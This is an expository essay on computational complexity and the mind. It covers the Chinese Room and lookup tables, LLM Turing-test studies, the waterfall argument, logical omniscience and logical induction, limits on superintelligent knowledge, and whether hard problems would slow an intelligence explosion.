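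Hector Levesque used the same idea against Searle in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), but replaced Chinese conversation with addition, which is easier to analyse. A man who can't add sits in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums. In one possible book, the first number sends him to a chapter, the second to a section of that chapter, and so on, until the twentieth leads him to a page with the answer. He would give the right answers without knowing how to add, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ pages. Any book that could exist would have to be far shorter. The obvious one lists the hundred sums of two single digits and explains how to carry, and a man who memorised it would have learned to add. Levesque concludes that Searle's answer to the System Reply fails because even this simple behaviour is too complex to produce without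 the appropriate mental qualities.

The example is persuasive about addition, but it is less clear that it carries over to Chinese. Searle could reply that the man has learned to manipulate digits without learning what numbers are, and nobody knows what a short rule book for conversation would contain.

Several critics of Searle, including the computer scientist Ian Parberry, had also discussed how large such a book would have to be. They generally argue that the Chinese Room seems convincing only because it leads us to picture something as simple as a giant table. To explain how a compact program could hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, and it would then have much of what we expect to find in a mind.

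Aaronson is extremely interested in the idea that a program's size could determine whether it is conscious, but he declines to endorse it. If the idea is right, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth has metaphysical significance, since two programs could give identical replies to everything and yet only one be conscious, purely because of their sizes. He admits that this would make his field look more important, and he is reluctant to take a position on such a serious question.

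Aaronson has reason to be careful. An efficient program that everyone agrees has a mind can be sped up by working out some of its replies in advance and storing them. Storing enough replies turns the program into the lookup table, and it is hard to name the step at which the mind disappears.

### Can people solve NP-complete problems?

If people could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, that would be excellent evidence for the inefficiency claim, assuming P ≠ NP. Aaronson sees no reason to think they can, and good reason to doubt it. Factoring is in NP, so people with this ability could also factor huge numbers, yet they are much worse at that than computers are. He doubts that unaided people can even solve every problem in P. Edmonds' method for pairing hotel guests runs in polynomial time, but few people could carry it out in their heads for a hundred guests.

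Aaronson stresses that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they usually mean that it appears to be at least as hard for people as for computers. If people have an advantage that no efficient program can match, it must lie elsewhere, and he considers two possibilities.

One possibility is that tasks such as writing poetry can't be efficiently translated into NP-complete problems, or vice versa. Oddly, this would mean that no polynomial-time program could even recognise great poetry, because if such a program existed, writing a great poem of a given length would be a search problem in NP.

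The other is that people are better at special cases with some large-scale structure. Anyone can see that if 1,001 pigeons have to share 1,000 holes, at least two must share a hole. Encoding the question for a satisfiability solver takes one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, just over a million in all. It also takes 1,001 clauses to require that every pigeon have a hole, and about 500 million more to forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. The solvers of 2011 would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Since the 1980s, researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms can't avoid taking exponentially many steps on this problem.

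But those theorems cover only certain styles of reasoning. A program that can add up inequalities can prove the pigeonhole principle in polynomial time, by deriving that the pigeons need at least 1,001 places and the holes provide at most 1,000. Aaronson writes that anyone who wants to base a test on higher-level patterns must say what those patterns are and why no efficient program could ever detect them. In 2011, he suggested that people might keep an advantage in searches such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and, "ironically", designing faster algorithms.

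### Language models take the test

In 2011 no program came close to passing the Turing test, so nobody could check the inefficiency claim against one that had passed. Jones and Bergen (2026) provide examples in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their results in 2025, and the published version adds a longer test.

The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program on a split screen, and then had to pick the person. Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In a second experiment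 with 205 new participants, the games lasted fifteen minutes.

The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human. A judge who guesses at random would do so half the time.

| Program | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
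| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticised the first version of this study because the same people played both judge and witness, the researchers didn't check that participants had understood the instructions, and a correct verdict earned no bonus. Nearly a quarter of judges took ELIZA for the human, which suggested to the critics that the set-up was flawed. They also cited two studies in which judges identified GPT-4-generation models as machines, 97% of the time in one and nine times out of ten in the other.

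In their own experiment, judges who talked to a single partner for two minutes recognised a program with a human persona 44% of the time. In a stricter version, judges talked to a person and a program side by side for five minutes, with a quiz and a bonus, and recognised the program 71% of the time. For a program without the persona, the rate rose from 68% in the first version to 93% in the stricter one. These results are some evidence that the conditions matter, but each group had only 29 to 41 judges, and too many conditions changed at once to tell which of them helped. The model was also several hundred times smaller than LLaMa-3.1-405B, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models. The fifteen-minute games resolve the complaint about time, but the complaint about incentives still stands, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing expert judges, bonuses and conversations of an hour or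 more.

What the models showed by passing is less clear. Judges mostly made small talk, which occurred in 61% of games, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When a witness didn't know something, judges often correctly took that as a sign of being human. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and no longer raw intelligence. Even the 73% is ambiguous, because a program that judges pick that often is not strictly indistinguishable from a person but fits their idea of a person better than the real person does.

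The inefficiency claim depends on how much computation the programs needed. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each fit on one large hard disk. The fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages. If those averaged only 30 characters, with half of them from the judge, the economical table would need about 10⁹⁹ entries. The model is far too small to contain such a table. Its running time is also modest. It computes each new word from the conversation so far, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

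However, the inefficiency claim is about growth, so success at fifteen minutes doesn't settle what happens at fifteen hours. There is little evidence on the effect of length. In the five-minute games, judges did better against LLaMa when they talked for longer, but in the fifteen-minute games the number of messages made no difference. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which participants tried to tell real group discussions from simulated ones, also found no significant effect of length. None of these results suggests that the resources a program needs explode as the conversation goes on. Someone who still holds the claim would have to name a longer or harder test that compact programs can't pass, and explain why the difficulty starts there.

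Kalai's variant is also less plausible now, because companies found these programs by training them on existing computers. The training text was written by people, however, so human brains helped the search a great deal. Penrose could reply that his argument was never about casual conversation. He could even accept the machine-checked proofs of 2026, because he never denied that computers can derive theorems from axioms. He denied that they can see that the axioms are consistent, and by the table argument, no test of bounded length could reveal whether they can.

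The models are also the first real test cases for the view that compactness indicates understanding. They can't be reciting stored conversations, so they must have some more general way of producing replies. It is unclear whether that involves concepts and reasoning. The same model's success rate with judges could drop from 73% to 36% without instructions about style, which suggests that a good part of its success came from style.

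### Does a waterfall play chess?

Searle also argued that whether something is a computation depends on how an observer interprets it, and that "the brain is a computer" therefore tells us nothing about the brain in particular. Hilary Putnam gave his own version of this argument.

Searle argued that if any waterfall can be read as running any program, then running a program can't be what gives a mind its thoughts. For example, the laws of physics turn four possible states of a waterfall, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, into four later states, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. These states can be labeled so that the waterfall computes any rule that rearranges the numbers 1 to 4. If the rule sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2, the early states are labeled 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and the later ones 3, 1, 4 and 2. With more states and other labels, the waterfall could compute chess moves or the factors of a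 number.

Aaronson considers what it would take to play chess with the waterfall. The player would need a reduction that turns a chess position into a state of the waterfall, and a good move would have to be easy to read from the state that follows. In the example above, whoever wrote the labels had to know the rule already. For chess, they would need either a table of positions, up to about 10⁷¹ of them by the rough count used earlier, or a program that works out the labels by working out the moves. Either way, the move would come entirely from the translation. He conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could do just as well without it, in about the same time and memory.

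Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they look for the hardest problems in P. If the translator may use polynomial time, it can solve the original problem itself and then pass on a trivial question with the same answer, so almost every problem in P would count as the hardest. They therefore limit the translator, typically to about log n bits of working memory for an input of size n. Aaronson similarly proposes that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's is meaningful only if a translator too weak to play chess can convert one into the other.

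The reply depends on a "reasonable" way of writing down the states of the waterfall. If the description of each later state already contains a good chess move, reading off the move takes almost no computation. A defender of Searle can object that calling this description unreasonable assumes that the waterfall isn't playing chess, which was the point at issue. Aaronson answers that every computational problem includes a commitment to some way of writing its inputs and outputs. Factoring would be trivial if numbers were always given as lists of their prime factors, but nobody would conclude that factoring is easy. And if describing the waterfall requires solving chess problems, the task is no longer just to simulate a waterfall.

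Computer scientists do proceed that way, but they have to decide what is reasonable, and Searle's complaint was that an observer has to decide. A better defence is to measure the complexity of the description as well. A short rule can turn the positions and speeds of the water into numbers without any knowledge of chess, whereas labels that interpret the water as playing chess need a huge table or a chess program. This difference doesn't depend on the observer. An objector could adopt a language in which the chess labels are the simple ones, much as Goodman's speakers find "grue" simpler than "green", but the dictionary between that language and ours would have to contain the chess program.

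None of this affects Searle's Chinese Room. The room's symbols are ordinary Chinese characters, and nobody chose them to make the man's work look like conversation. Searle can therefore agree that the room really computes and still deny that it understands.

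## What an agent with limited computing time can know, 1962 to 2026

In the standard formal theories of knowledge, an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows, which is far more than any person or computer could work out. Under these theories, anyone who knows the axioms of mathematics also knows every theorem, and anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

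### Hintikka's problem

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave these theories their usual form in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In his account, an agent knows whatever is true in all the possible worlds, or ways things might be, that she can't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but not see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possible worlds. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. The dog never barks, so she can't tell the remaining two apart. She therefore knows that there is a hen, but not whether there is a dog.

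Suppose Zoe also knows the axioms of arithmetic. They are true in both of her remaining worlds, and so is everything that follows from them. She therefore knows every theorem of arithmetic, including those nobody has proved yet.

Hintikka himself wrote that it is "clearly inadmissible" to conclude that someone knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since they may not see the connection. He replied that his logic describes what is implicit in a person's knowledge. He called it "indefensible" to deny a consequence of what one knows, even a consequence one has not noticed. Critics objected that he was finding fault with the claim, when the real cause of the denial is the person's limited power to reason.

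Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four later approaches. The first lists the sentences an agent knows. The second requires that the agent also be aware of a sentence before she counts as knowing it. The third adds impossible worlds, which contain contradictions that the agent hasn't spotted. All three can describe someone who knows the axioms but not the theorems, though the theorist has to specify which theorems she misses. The fourth, algorithmic knowledge, defines what an agent knows by the procedure she uses to answer questions, and it comes closest to explaining why some consequences are harder to know than others.

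### Checking 138 beliefs

In *Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic* (1984), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how soon even a modest part of omniscience, knowing whether one's beliefs contradict each other, becomes unattainable. A truth table can check this, but it has one line for every combination of true and false among the basic statements, so n independent statements need 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He found that in twenty billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe, it couldn't finish the table for about 138 statements.

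The figure is right to within a statement or two. A proton is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, so light crosses it in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In twenty billion years the computer could check some 10⁴¹ lines, slightly fewer than the 2¹³⁷ that 137 statements need. With the present estimate of 13.8 billion years, 136 statements are too many. Using all the matter in the observable universe, by Lloyd's estimate, raises the limit only to about 400 statements.

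Like Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, this calculation rules out only one method, in this case writing out the whole table. Checking such beliefs for consistency is the satisfiability problem, and modern programs solve many formulas with thousands of variables without writing out the table. But satisfiability is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can check every set of beliefs. In a logic that also has "for all" and "there exists", Turing's theorem implies that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows.

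### The factors of 1591

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Aaronson discusses, sharpened the problem with an arithmetic example. Most people can confirm in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1591, because it is (40 + 3) × (40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. But most couldn't give the prime factors of 1591 if asked. Both questions are about the same fact, so it is unclear whether these people know the prime factors.

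Stalnaker's example shows that the effort needed to work something out can depend on how the question is worded. This is a problem for defining knowledge as whatever people can work out with little effort, because a theory of knowledge should also cover what people know when nobody is asking.

Aaronson proposes starting from a different use of the word "know". Asking whether someone knows Spanish, or the rules of bridge, amounts to asking whether they can answer an unlimited range of questions in a reasonable time. He suggests that knowing in this sense means having a fast method for an infinite family of questions, and that it is more basic than knowing single facts. Schoolchildren learn a fast method for questions about products, such as "Is 1591 = 43 × 37?", but nobody has a fast method on an ordinary computer for factoring questions, such as "What are the prime factors of 1591?"

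The difference is slight for a number as small as 1591, because someone who tries the primes in order reaches 37 on the twelfth attempt. RSA depends on how large the difference becomes when the primes have hundreds of digits.

The proposal also covers knowledge that people can't put into words. A four-year-old won't understand the statement that addition is commutative, but she won't try to make a stack of books taller by reordering them. In Aaronson's terms, she has a method that gives the right answer for any particular pair of numbers, but no method for judging statements about all numbers.

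### Cobham's rules

Methods can be combined, just as facts can. Someone with fast methods for computing two quantities also has a fast method for computing their sum. If we keep applying rules like this, do we end up with an agent that can compute anything?

The answer is no, because of a result that Alan Cobham published in 1965. Cobham looked for rules that would generate all the feasible functions of whole numbers without mentioning a computer or a time limit. In the version Aaronson gives, they amount to the following:

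- Some simple functions are feasible, including addition, multiplication, counting the binary digits of a number, and reading or changing one of those digits.
- Using the result of one feasible function as the input to another is feasible, and so is computing two functions and keeping both results.
- The "smash function", which turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n², is feasible.
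- Repeating a feasible step is feasible, as many times as some number already obtained has digits, provided that the step never makes its input longer.

The functions that these rules generate are exactly those that a computer can compute in polynomial time. From a number with 100 digits, the smash function produces one with about 10,000 digits, and a second use produces one with about 100 million. Under the rule about repetition, a method can then repeat a step about 100 million times. But each method uses the smash function a fixed number of times, so the number of repetitions grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which is far slower than 2ⁿ.

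The condition on length is also necessary. Without it, a method could start from 2 and square the result 100 times, which would give a number with about 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits.

Applying the rules of deduction to the axioms of arithmetic without limit yields every theorem, however long its proof, but applying Cobham's rules without limit yields only methods that run in polynomial time. These methods can't include perfect play in generalised chess, because P is known to differ from EXP, and they can't include a method for satisfiability if P ≠ NP. Aaronson also gives a more general reason why the rules can't lead to omniscience. They generate only as many functions as there are whole numbers, and the set of all functions is larger, so some functions must be missing, but we can't tell from this argument which ones.

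### Three objections

One of Aaronson's three objections to his own proposal is that an agent who already has every polynomial-time method could never learn a new one. Before 2002, nobody knew a primality test that provably ran in polynomial time. But such a test existed, so Cobham's rules already generated it and, under the model, every mathematician already had it. Aaronson answers that people may have an ability without knowing it. He admits that this calls for a further theory of how people know about algorithms. He still counts his proposal as progress because it explains some ignorance. People may be unable to factor large numbers because no fast method exists, rather than because they have overlooked one.

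A question can also belong to several families, and it is unclear which one to use. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of "Is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and of "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find trivial. For Aaronson, knowing the answer means having a fast method for some family that includes the question and recognising that the question belongs to it, which here requires noticing the final 0.

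His last objection concerns ordinary chess. Cobham's rules explain why nobody knows how to play perfectly on boards of every size. But working out perfect play on an 8 × 8 board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, and any fixed number counts as polynomial. Taken literally, then, the rules don't explain why someone who has learned the game shouldn't also know the best first move. Aaronson replies that growth rates have proved a good guide in practice, so they count as an explanation until someone shows that the constants are absurd.

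For chess, it seems better to use the number of steps itself. At a billion steps a second, 10⁶⁰ steps take about 3 × 10⁴³ years, which explains why no one knows the best first move, even with present-day computers. A kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's speed limit would need only about 63 years, ignoring the storage needed for the positions. Perfect play in ordinary chess is therefore beyond present engineering, but neither complexity theory nor Lloyd's speed limit rules it out permanently.

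Aaronson concludes that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. The theory addresses only the limiting case in which questions grow without bound. He compares this to physics, where researchers understand gravitational entropy best in the extreme case of black holes.

### Probabilities don't remove the difficulty

An agent that can't prove a statement may still consider it likely, but standard probability theory also assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, "the digit is a 7" follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. A perfectly rational agent would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2,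 without doing any calculation.

Even when the only uncertainty is about the world, calculating a probability can be infeasible. A Bayesian network, a common way to describe such uncertainty, consists of variables such as diseases and symptoms. Each variable depends directly on a few others and has a small table of probabilities. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values, so an agent with unlimited computing time could calculate, say, the chance of measles given a rash and a fever.

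Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing such probabilities exactly is NP-hard. Any satisfiability formula can be turned into a network in which a fair coin sets each variable to true or false. Each clause gets its own node, and a chain of "and" nodes combines them, so that the last node is true exactly when every clause holds. The probability that this last node is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. For the three-clause formula used earlier it is ¼, and with the fourth clause it drops to 0. Deciding whether the probability is above zero is therefore as hard as satisfiability.

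An agent can often get a rough estimate easily. Ten thousand simulated runs of the network will usually give the probability of the last node to within one percentage point. Simulation stops working when the agent wants to know how probable something is given improbable evidence. Suppose the evidence is that a formula with 100 variables is true, and only one assignment satisfies it. Only about one run in 10³⁰ will match that evidence, and the agent can use only the runs that match.

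Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. Suppose a fast program could always estimate the probability of one thing given another with an error below ½. It could then solve satisfiability:

1. Ask for the probability that the first coin is heads, given that the formula is true. If every satisfying assignment has heads, the probability is 1 and the estimate must be above ½. If every one has tails, the estimate must be below ½.
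2. Fix the coin on the side that the estimate favours. If the formula had a satisfying assignment, it still has one.
3. Repeat this for each of the other coins.
4. Check the resulting assignment. If it fails, the formula has no satisfying assignment.

A program that always answers ½ is never off by more than ½. If P ≠ NP, no fast program can guarantee even a slightly smaller error for every network.

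These are also worst-case results. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) mentions two easier kinds of network. Inference is fast on networks shaped roughly like a tree, and Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised approximation for networks without extreme probabilities. The tables in the network built from a formula contain almost nothing but zeros and ones, the most extreme probabilities possible, but a doctor's network may contain very few of them. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) says that one can often remove unnecessary complexity from a particular network before the calculation.

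### Betting on unproved statements

*Logical Induction* came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to know what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, such as a claim about the digit of π.

"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary stock exchange for statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. A slow program lists theorems day after day. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time and look at the prices to decide what to buy and sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

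Suppose no fast program can predict distant digits of π, and one in ten of them is a 7, as appears to be the case. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for ever larger n, a trader could sell a share for every n. It would receive 15 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average, so its profits would grow without limit. The requirement rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

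Prices must also become consistent with the logical connections between statements that are still unsettled. Suppose that "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" each cost 60 cents, although the program can print only one digit. A trader who sells a share of each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake for other programs, the trader could earn at least 20 cents each time.

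*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the method deals with statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure the chance of a proof rather than the chance of truth. In each assignment, either a statement or its negation is true, so one share of each is together worth exactly a dollar. The two prices must therefore come to add up to a dollar, even if neither statement is ever proved.

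Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices:

1. Make a list that includes every polynomial-time trader, and on day n let the first n of them trade.
2. Scale down each trader's bets so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget, and merge the traders into one big trader, with less weight for those further down the list.
3. Search through all possible lists of prices until one turns up at which the big trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever statements are true.

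The big trader can then never gain more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which totals less than a dollar. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the big trader could too, so none can. Suitable prices always exist because a trader's bets have to change smoothly with the price. If it buys at 20 cents and sells at 30, it does neither at some price in between.

The algorithm is computable but too slow to be practical. For any fixed power of n, the list contains traders that take that many steps, and from some day on the algorithm has to run them, so its running time exceeds every polynomial. To set the budgets, it must also consider every truth assignment that the known theorems allow, which for 138 independent statements means every row of Cherniak's truth table. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't select which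 questions to spend computing time on, and most of its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the same criterion as a response to the problem Hintikka noticed. The criterion gives a precise meaning to being reasonable without being omniscient. But the only reasoner known to meet it is one that nobody could run for long, so the criterion is still an ideal, though a less extreme one than Hintikka's.

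### What a superintelligence could not know

A superintelligence would also have limited time and memory, so it would not know everything that follows from what it knows. This claim is proved in some cases, depends on a conjecture in others, and is merely likely in still others.

**Perfect play on large boards.** No program on an ordinary computer can play perfect chess on n × n boards in polynomial time. This has been proved, but the same claim about quantum computers is only a conjecture. A superintelligence very likely couldn't play perfectly on a particular large board, such as 30 × 30, but the theorem doesn't prove this because it only covers how computing time grows with board size. The superintelligence could still beat every opponent it met and play simple endings perfectly. Programs have already solved every ending in ordinary chess with up to seven pieces.

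An agent might even know which player can win a game without knowing how. In Hex, the first player can always win from an empty board. The game can't end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players would then have winning strategies, which is impossible. This proves that the first player can win on a 1,000 × 1,000 board, but it doesn't identify any winning moves.

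If one-way functions exist, a superintelligence could not work out the keys of a good cipher or learn certain simple rules from examples. The existence of one-way functions is a conjecture, and the security of any particular cipher, such as RSA, is even less certain.

One kind of cipher has been proved unbreakable, however much computing the attacker has. Suppose Alice shifts each letter of her message along the alphabet by a separate random amount, known only to her and Bob, and never reuses those amounts. An encrypted Q could equally well stand for any letter, so the encrypted text contains no information about the message except its length. A superintelligence could still notice who writes to whom, and when. It could also get the list of shifts some other way, such as from a poorly protected computer.

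**Exact optima.** If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can find the shortest tour for every list of cities. But researchers have found the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, which suggests that a superintelligence would often succeed on the lists that matter to people. The new 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 also show that researchers can misjudge how hard such problems are, so nobody can say with confidence how long a list would have to be before a superintelligence couldn't solve it.

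A superintelligence could often get close to the best answer, though problems like Clique are hard even to approximate. It might also have the best answer without knowing that it is the best, as Helsgaun did for more than a year with his traveling salesman tour of Sweden.

Gödel's question of whether a statement has a short proof is NP-complete, so only a conjecture rules out a superintelligence that could always answer it quickly. If the proof can be any length, Turing's theorem rules out any program that always answers correctly. In either case, the superintelligence could check any proof it was shown, find many others, and give sensible odds on the rest, as a logical inductor does. But failing to find a proof would not show that none exists unless the search had been exhaustive.

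Some provable statements have no proof that anyone could write down. Take a formal system that proves only true statements, and a statement in it that amounts to "this statement has no proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, so it must be true. It can also be proved in the system, by checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it. Every proof of it in the system therefore has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A superintelligence could never write one out, but it could know from the argument above that the statement is true.

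**Systems that have to be simulated.** Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without calculating the Moon's position for every hour in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate every step. He called this computational irreducibility.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the first row has a single black cell, a program can find any cell in the trillionth row by comparing a few dozen binary digits, without computing the earlier rows. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if only its left neighbour was black, or if its left neighbour was white and the cell itself, its right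 neighbour or both were black. The column below the starting cell looks random. Wolfram conjectured that it has no such shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

The general claim is easier to prove. A construction like the one that separates P from EXP shows that no single method can predict, in far fewer than t steps, what every program will do after t steps. This doesn't settle which particular systems have shortcuts. For economies, brains and most other natural systems, irreducibility is at best likely, since nobody has shown that a good approximate shortcut doesn't exist.

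Even if a system is irreducible, a superintelligence could predict its averages, such as the share of black cells in a long stretch of rule 30. It could also simulate the system faster than the system runs. A computer that performs a billion steps a second takes about twelve days to run a program of 10¹⁵ steps, and one a thousand times faster takes about 17 minutes.

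## Whether hard problems would keep a superintelligence weak, 2011 to 2026

A machine that couldn't break a good cipher or play perfect chess on large boards might still be far more powerful than people. Some writers, however, have argued that hard problems would stop any machine from getting far ahead of people. They are arguing against the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. A very fast intelligence explosion is called a "hard takeoff" or "foom".

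By 2011 the objection from complexity theory had reached LessWrong, an internet forum where many participants took the prospect of superintelligence seriously. The thread *What To Do* began with the mathematical physicist John Baez's reasons for working on environmental problems rather than AI. One participant wrote that a machine improving its own software would run into widely believed limits such as P ≠ NP. Another replied that a codebreaker needs the exact answer, but someone looking for a good design can often accept a nearly optimal one, or any that beats people's guesses. The objector partly agreed, writing that for some problems on networks, getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it, but that cases that arise in practice probably contain regularities a program can exploit.

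In the comments on another forum post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a proponent of the objection admitted that almost all the relevant limits were conjectures and worried about a bias towards finding one's own field relevant.

### Naam's calculation

In February 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam quantified the objection in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He began with chemistry, where the exact equations for atoms are so hard to solve that nobody uses them for systems of more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even with the fastest of these, the work grows as N², where N is the size of the system. Naam suggested that designing a mind might be a problem of this sort.

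The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes the calculation from the first post. Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, and concluded that it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. He didn't show the steps, but these give his figure:

1. Give the team an ability of 1, and let a mind of ability a cost a² units of work.
2. A designer works at a rate equal to its ability, so the AI does two units of work in the time the team does one.
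3. Two units pay for a mind of ability √2, or about 1.41.
4. The new mind is 1.41 times as able as the team, but 1.41 is only about 70% of 2.

This can't be right as a forecast. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally able successor with almost no work. In the calculation, the AI also has less time than the team had. A mind of ability 2 takes four units of work on the same scale, so the team must have worked for four periods to build it, while the AI gets only one.

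Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the post, changed the figures. The second AI is now 40% more intelligent than the first, the third is 19% more intelligent than the second, and the series tops out at double the first. These numbers follow if every designer gets the same four periods:

| Designer | Its ability | Work done in four periods | Ability of the mind it builds | Gain over the designer |
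|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| First AI | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 11.3 | 3.36 | 19% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 13.5 | 3.67 | 9% |

The abilities creep towards 4 and never pass it.

The ceiling, however, comes from the fixed deadline. If each AI could take as long as it needed to build a mind twice as able as itself, progress would slow but never stop. The first AI, which needs 16 units of work and does two per period, would take eight periods, its successor 16, and the next 32. If the number of computers also doubled with each generation, every doubling of ability would take four periods, and ability would grow exponentially. Naam acknowledged that his second post left out the benefit of new hardware arriving over time, though it did count hardware that the AI designed for itself.

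The outlook for the AI is worse if difficulty grows exponentially, which Naam thought quite likely. If each extra unit of ability doubles the computing power needed, then doubling the computers adds only about one unit. The outlook is better if difficulty grows more slowly than ability, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes a similar threshold for research on AI software. Above the threshold, the doublings get faster even on a fixed stock of computers, at least until the returns worsen. Below it, they get slower and progress eventually stalls.

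We can't determine from complexity theory which case is real. Naam took his exponent from chemistry by analogy, and no theorem connects the difficulty of simulating molecules to that of designing minds. The exponent also depends on how intelligence is measured, and nobody knows how to measure it on a scale like this. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh remarks that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

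Naam's evidence from industry is better. He regards corporations as having far more than human intelligence, and his example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors helped to design the next generation, yet the doubling time of computing power stayed roughly constant. This counts against the idea that any such loop must speed up. But a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, and most people would say that Intel's products changed the world a great deal.

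Other writers responded within days. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely in our lifetimes. Hertling's *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) disagreed, but compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### The argument as a chain of premises

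Walsh gave a more general version of this argument. He wrote that even exponential improvement in computers can't overcome computational complexity. It can't keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and no improvement makes an uncomputable problem computable. In 2016 he still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, and he was arguing only against a runaway increase in intelligence after that.

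Gwern reconstructed the stronger claim, that AI would make little difference to the world, in order to criticise it. Slightly condensed, it has six premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can do such tasks only when the inputs are small.
3. The best agent can therefore handle inputs only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly larger rewards.
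5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference too.

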